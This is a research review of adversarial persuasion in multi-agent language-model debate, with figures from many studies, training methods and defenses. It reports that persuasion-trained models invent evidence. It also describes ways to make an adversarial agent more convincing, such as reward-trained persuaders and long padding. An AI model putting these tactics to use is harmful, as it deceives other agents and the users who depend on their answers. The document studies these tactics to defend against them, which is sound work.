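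When agents reconsidered their answers with no peer present, 452 of the 1,918 answers that were correct at first (23.6%) became wrong. Another 744 changes replaced one wrong answer with another, bringing the harmful-revision rate to 62%. But 727 changes corrected a mistake, more than the 452 that introduced one, so accuracy rose by 5.3 points.

How often a re-questioned model changes its answers depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. On the questions they disputed, copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of their answers without peers, while copies of Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt said to answer again and 16.7% when it said to reconsider. GPT-4o is also likely to be unsure about the disputed MMLU-Pro questions, so 37% is too high a baseline for a whole dataset.

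### Why better individual answers left the vote unchanged

On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 42.17% of the time when they reconsidered alone and 45.87% of the time when they saw their peers' answers and reasoning, a gain of about 192 correct answers out of 5,200. The majority vote over all questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, because full debate corrected 107 majority answers that were wrong after agents reconsidered alone but introduced errors in 107 others.

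The majority answer of five agents switches between right and wrong only when the number of correct agents moves between two and three. Suppose that reconsidering alone leaves three agents correct on question 1, two on question 2 and three on question 3, while debate leaves five, three and two. Debate produces two more correct answers in total, but the majority is still right on two of the three questions, because it gains question 2 and loses question 3. The two extra correct answers on question 1 don't change the result because the majority there was already correct.

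An adversary's effect can be hidden in the same way, when it persuades an honest agent but the correct answer keeps its majority.

### Pressure from a wrong majority

Once an adversary has persuaded one of the two honest agents in a group of three, the other faces a wrong majority, and the persuaded agent sees most of the group giving its new answer.

Hao and colleagues' data show how hard it is for a lone agent to keep a correct answer. The table covers agents that started with a correct answer and kept it when asked to reconsider without peers. It gives the share that then adopted a wrong answer from one of their four peers.

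| Peers sharing the correct answer | Saw only answers | Also saw reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% |

An isolated agent with a correct answer nearly always gave it up after reading its peers' reasoning, although only 98 agents were in that position. Agents with the support of even one peer were clearly less likely to give up. None of these peers was an adversary, so isolation alone can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer, as happened in the second exchange of the buffer-overflow debate.

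Isolation does much less harm on questions that a model finds easy. In another test, Hao and colleagues used 14,055 cases in which both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had first answered correctly. They showed each model three anonymous votes for one wrong option and one for the correct option, without any reasoning. GPT-4o abandoned the correct answer in 5.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91%. The corresponding rate for GPT-4o in the table is 41.6%, probably because the table includes only disputed questions, whereas the models could reliably answer most of the 14,055 cases.

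*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) studied agents in a position closer to that of the persuaded agent. Honest agents solved logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. Agents in a wrong majority ended the discussion with the correct answer in 3.6 to 34.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, GPT-5 mini reached 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate in one of its teams. Agents in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time.

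A wrong majority is harder to undo when it includes an adversary. Suppose the third agent is correct and each honest member of a wrong majority corrects itself with probability r, independently of the other. If both members are honest, at least one corrects itself with probability 1 − (1 − r)². If one is an adversary that never changes its answer, the probability is r. The adversary therefore lowers the chance of restoring a correct majority from 57% to 34% when r = 0.344, and from 7% to under 4% when r = 0.036. This helps explain why honest groups in the nine-round test didn't recover. The puzzle experiment had no adversary, though, and its rates may not apply to other tasks.

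### Agreement without independence

Honest debate also makes agents more likely to be wrong together. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies of a model with a control in which the copies reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-4-E4B on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. For some questions, the correct response is to refuse a harmful request or decline to answer. The accuracy comparisons leave out questions with no reference answer, a numerical answer, or a response that the scoring program couldn't read.

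| Model | Accuracy after debate, compared with the initial vote | Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama | +0.5 points | +7.4 points |
| Gemma | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

The gain for Llama could be chance. All three models became more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer, even though debate didn't make the vote less accurate.

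The researchers express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters, 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. There are three effective voters when the agents make independent mistakes (ρ = 0) and only one when they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the initial answers differed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters (ρ from about 0.97 to 0.90), compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the agents reconsidered alone (ρ from about 0.38 to 0.21).

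By then, 94 to 99% of the groups that had started in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% without debate. A reader therefore can't count three matching final answers as three separate confirmations. If an adversary always gives a wrong answer, the agents can be unanimous only when they are all wrong, so unanimity means that the answer is wrong.

Batra and colleagues also tested what makes an agent switch answers. They removed either the reasoning or the final-answer line from the peers' messages and measured how this changed the ratio of the probability of a peer's answer to that of the agent's previous answer. For Qwen, seeing only the final answers multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning multiplied it by about 3.7. Reasoning often reveals the answer, so the two effects aren't cleanly separate, but the results suggest that an adversary's reasoning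 matters more than its answer alone.

Many switches happened before the agent had written any reasoning. The researchers made agents choose an answer right after reading their peers' messages. Among the Qwen agents that went on to change their answers, 65.4% already chose the new one at that point, compared with 22.3% in the control without peers. An agent may therefore write its explanation for switching to fit a choice it has already made. This could be why the agents in the buffer-overflow debate gave such vague reasons for changing to B.

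### What an adversary adds

Reconsideration can't explain most of the damage in the 2024 experiment. It changed many of GPT-4o's answers but made them more accurate on average. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in Batra and colleagues' experiment, however, so it may have contributed to the losses of some weaker models. But GPT-3.5's honest agents moved towards the particular wrong answer assigned to an adversary, and reconsidering alone would give them no reason to do that.

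Weak and misinformed peers explain more of an adversary's effect, because they pull other agents towards specific wrong answers. But an adversary also causes disagreement on easy questions, where honest agents would usually have agreed on the correct answer.

An adversary also seems to overturn majorities more often than an honest dissenter does. Batra and colleagues found that among honest groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 17 to 27% abandoned the majority's original answer, sometimes because the dissenter was right. Judging by the scores from the 2024 debates on MMLU, GPT-3.5 groups with an adversary ended with a wrong answer on at least 48% of the questions that both honest agents had first answered correctly. For GPT-4o, the minimum is only 2%, so the models' susceptibility matters as much as the presence of an adversary.

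Comparisons between separate experiments don't show how much of this difference the adversary caused. The same-family control by Nilayam and colleagues is stronger evidence because it kept the model and questions the same. In that control, an adversarial copy of Llama more than doubled the flip rate.

The comparisons don't show whether telling an adversary to persuade the others adds to the harm from an agent that is wrong on nearly every question and never changes its answer. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that frequent dissent alone can cause much of the harm, since their misinformed agents influenced the group without being unusually convincing. But they didn't test an agent told to persuade the others. An experiment could measure how much those instructions add by giving one agent a false passage in some debates and an adversary's instructions in others, with the same target answer.

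## Trained persuaders, reasoning models and trained resistance

In most debate experiments, the adversary is an ordinary model following written instructions. An attacker could instead train a model to persuade, and a defender could train models to resist. Research on both mostly uses exchanges in which one model tries to change another's answer and no third agent can object. These exchanges show how easily a model can be persuaded, but not how often a group would reach the wrong answer.

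### Training a model to persuade

In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates a model's responses, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. To train a persuader, researchers let it argue with a second model, the listener, and reward it for moving the listener towards a target position. *ToMAP* (2025) describes a version that scores each turn by how much the listener's agreement rises afterwards. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes one that also probes the listener's belief during the conversation. Persuaders trained this way did better than models that had only received instructions or were rewarded only for the final outcome.

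An attacker may not need access to models to mislead them. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to persuade about as well as much larger models, and its gains carried over to other kinds of listeners. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs* also worked on listeners that were not used in its training.

### Why trained persuaders invent evidence

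Training a model to persuade can also teach it to invent evidence. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using a setting where invented evidence is fairly easy to detect. They used records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. The persuader plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. The listener plays a juror and reports its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The persuader's reward depends almost entirely on how far that probability rises.

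With a skeptical juror that started at 0.1, the average rise was 0.49 for an untrained Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for an untrained Qwen3-8B. After training, it was 0.86 for both, out of a possible 0.9, which brought the juror close to certainty. Fabricated claims grew from about one per trial to more than six. The persuaders also invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

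The reward did not favor honest arguments over dishonest ones. Wei and colleagues found that false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were associated with larger increases in belief, but so was logical argument. Training could therefore reinforce whichever of these was easiest for a model to produce.

The models may not have invented all of these claims deliberately. When the researchers asked them whether their fabricated claims were true, versions from later in training accepted more of them than earlier versions did. Yet any given version recognized claims invented late in training as false more easily than those invented early, so the fabrications had become more obvious even as the juror became more convinced.

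These results have two limitations. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and counted the fabrications, so its blind spots could affect both measures. The prosecutor also argued for conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty, so a rise in belief does not necessarily mean a loss of accuracy.

The researchers reduced the fabrication most by combining instructions about acceptable strategies, examples of honest arguments and a penalty for dishonest ones. This combination helps a developer who wants an honest negotiator, but an attacker would have no reason to use it.

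The main evidence that training matters in group debate is still *Persuasion from Within* by Ju and colleagues, in which a trained adversary did about four times as much damage as one that only selected its best arguments. Training meant to improve debate could also add to the danger. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which trained models to revise errors through debate, warns that more coherent debaters could amplify biased arguments or manipulate users.

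### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working, often called thinking, before they answer. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes them more persuasive and harder to persuade. In the main tests, one persuader sent a single message to one listener. The listener had already answered an MMLU question correctly, and the message explained why a particular wrong option made sense. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the listener then chose that option.

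Zhao and colleagues paired seven models, three of which could run with or without thinking. Sending the listener the persuader's thinking along with its argument raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 points. But when the listener saw only the finished argument, turning thinking on changed the persuasion rate by an average of −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. The researchers suggest that a model told to defend a wrong answer may come across conflicting points as it thinks, which weaken its argument.

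The 21-point gain therefore applies to a debate only if agents can read each other's thinking. Many commercial systems hide it.

Thinking also helped listeners resist persuasion. With it, the persuasion rate fell by 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its argument and by 10.4 points when the persuader also sent its thinking. Models without a thinking mode resisted slightly better when prompted to work step by step.

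A listener can still reason its way to the wrong answer. In one case, the listener had to identify which animals were the source of the influenza viruses behind most pandemics. The correct answer was pigs, but the persuader argued for humans, claiming that a virus has to adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic. The listener first considered where the viruses came from, which was the right question, but then turned to the persuader's point about where pandemics spread and chose humans.

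More capable listeners were generally harder to persuade, but more capable persuaders were not clearly more persuasive. Laustsen and colleagues similarly found that the model being influenced matters more than the one influencing it. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model more persuasive even when greater general ability does not.

### Length without reasoning

To find out why visible thinking persuades, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with padding, random text or a repeated conclusion, each exactly as long as the thinking it replaced. Hunyuan-7B was the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B the listener.

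| Text sent with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random text | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced about four-fifths of the gain from real thinking, and a repeated conclusion produced a larger gain than real thinking did. The effect of padding grew with its length. Twenty tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) left the rate almost unchanged at 47.0%, while a thousand raised it to 67.8%.

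Repetition seems to matter less than the table suggests. In a further test, the researchers fixed the length at 362 tokens, the average length of the original thinking, and varied how often the conclusion appeared among the padding. The rate was 73 to 74% when the conclusion appeared once and no higher when it appeared ten times, so one clear restatement of the answer inside a long message was enough.

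The content of the thinking still mattered, since Gemini's thinking made the argument less persuasive than no thinking did. Thinking also reduced Gemini's own persuasiveness more than any other model's, so its thinking text may have contained doubts about the assigned answer.

These figures come from one pair of small models, and Qwen2.5-7B had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The correct option was always A and the wrong target always D. Swapping them changed the rates but not the pattern across models. A stronger listener might not be swayed by padding, but the result is a reason to limit how much each debater can write.

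In a group debate, an agent that has switched to the wrong answer also argues for it. Zhao and colleagues simulated this with chains, in which one model tries to persuade a second, and the second passes its answer and its own argument to a third. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan in 54.2% of cases directly, but in only 19.6% when the argument went through Llama 3 8B. A chain can fail at either step, and the researchers think the middle model also loses some of the original reasoning. The last agent in a debate is more exposed to persuasion than the last model in a chain, because it reads both the adversary and the agent that has switched.

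### A prompt for spotting bad arguments

Zhao and colleagues also tried a defense that requires no training. They prompted the listener to identify anything misleading, incorrect or irrelevant in the message, explain why it should be ignored, and decide from its own knowledge. With Llama 3 8B as the persuader, the prompt clearly lowered the persuasion rate for several listeners, including some that had been easy to persuade. The paper shows the sizes of the reductions only in a chart.

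The prompt asks for much more than the warning in the 2024 debates, which was only that some agents might try to confuse the others. The extra work this prompt requires may account for part of its benefit, since the ordinary prompt allowed only a one-letter response. But asking for step-by-step work had only a slight effect in the other test, so the instruction to look for faults probably helped too.

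In these tests, the listener always started with the right answer and the message was always wrong, so a listener that rejected every message would get a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt can also keep a listener from changing its mind when it should, and that a persuader could adapt to the prompt.

### The cost of resistance

Let p be the share of questions an agent answers correctly at first, h the probability that debate talks it out of a correct answer, and c the probability that debate corrects a wrong one. After the debate, its accuracy is p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c, so debate changes it by

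(1 − p)c − ph.

An agent that never changes its answer has h = 0 and c = 0. Debate can't harm it, but a group of such agents does exactly as well as a vote on its initial answers, while using more compute.

Partial stubbornness doesn't solve the problem either. An agent might start with accuracy p = 0.8, abandon a correct answer with probability h = 0.1 and correct a wrong one with probability c = 0.3. Debate lowers its accuracy by 2 points, because it loses 8 points and gains 6. If training halves both h and c, debate still lowers accuracy by 1 point. If training halves only h, debate raises accuracy by 2 points. The agent has to become more selective about when it changes its answer, and at this starting accuracy debate helps only if c is more than four times h.

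If the large Llama agents in the mixed panels that Nilayam and colleagues tested had ignored every peer, they would have avoided the damage from an adversarial gpt-oss-120b but missed the larger gain from an honest one.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found a similar pattern in other group debates, on logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 rated the reasoning in each debate from 1 to 4. Agents that followed a highly rated argument, whether their own or a peer's, finished with the correct answer more than 90% of the time. For all but one of the models, agents that didn't were correct less than 55% of the time. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of open-mindedness, since DeepSeek-R1 probably rated arguments higher when it could tell they were right.

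### Training both sides of the balance

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made an early attempt to train models to be selective in this way. They generated branching dialogues in which one model tries to change another's answer, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. They then trained models to prefer replies that accept corrections and reject errors. Training only one of these behaviors can produce a model that rejects good advice or one that accepts anything.

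In debates between a stronger and a weaker model, the team's accuracy before training depended heavily on which model answered first, and could drop to the weaker model's level. After balanced training, the order mattered less and the stronger model more consistently raised the weaker one's performance. These were actual debates, but both participants were honest, and a weaker model that is sometimes wrong and can be corrected is an easier test than an adversary that never gives way.

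In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Tan, Chin and colleagues exposed models to several turns of either misleading or corrective persuasion in one-to-one conversations. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27.32% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, a single copy had scored about 75% on questions from the same collection. So although GPT-4o resisted an adversary in the 2024 group debates, it can often give in to sustained one-to-one persuasion. Tan and colleagues also found that training on both kinds of persuasion made a model more resistant to errors and more open to corrections, whereas training on resistance alone did not achieve both.

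*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports less encouraging results for the model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained from Llama-3.1-8B and released. It compares that model with the original Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had to settle a disagreement with an opposing argument it had generated itself.

| Model | Accuracy after the disagreement | Gave in to the opposing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.8% | 4.4% |
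| With balanced training | 51.4% | 4.2% |
| With training on self-disagreement | 58.5% | 2.2% |

On this test, balanced training made almost no difference. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points, about as much as it varies between repeated draws. The third model was trained for the kind of task in the test, on different data and in a single run, so its lead doesn't show that its method is better in general. A model may also handle its own counterarguments differently from another agent's. But the result is a reason to doubt that a model trained to weigh one kind of argument will weigh every kind well.

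The starting model may limit what training can do. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) examines fine-tuning meant to help models spot persuasive tactics and keep correct answers over several turns, again in one-to-one conversations. Resistance varied widely across models.

### Changing what agents read

Some recent methods for group debate change what agents send each other instead of relying on each agent to resist persuasion. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) starts from the premise that ordinary debate can fail in two ways at once. A correct agent may give in to the number of peers against it, while agents with different errors never learn which step of their own work was wrong. Its method has agents write advice for a particular peer, based on that peer's response. Specific advice could make a good correction easier to recognize, but an adversary could use the same channel to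 tailor its argument to each honest agent.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) describes a separate model that learns which peers each agent should read in the next round. The model uses the agents' uncertainty and their tendency to consult one another, and is meant to block harmful responses while letting useful ones through. If it worked against an adversary, honest agents could stay open to correction without reading the worst arguments. But it would have to select peers by more than their apparent certainty, because an adversary that defends one answer in every round may seem surer than an honest agent that is still checking its work.
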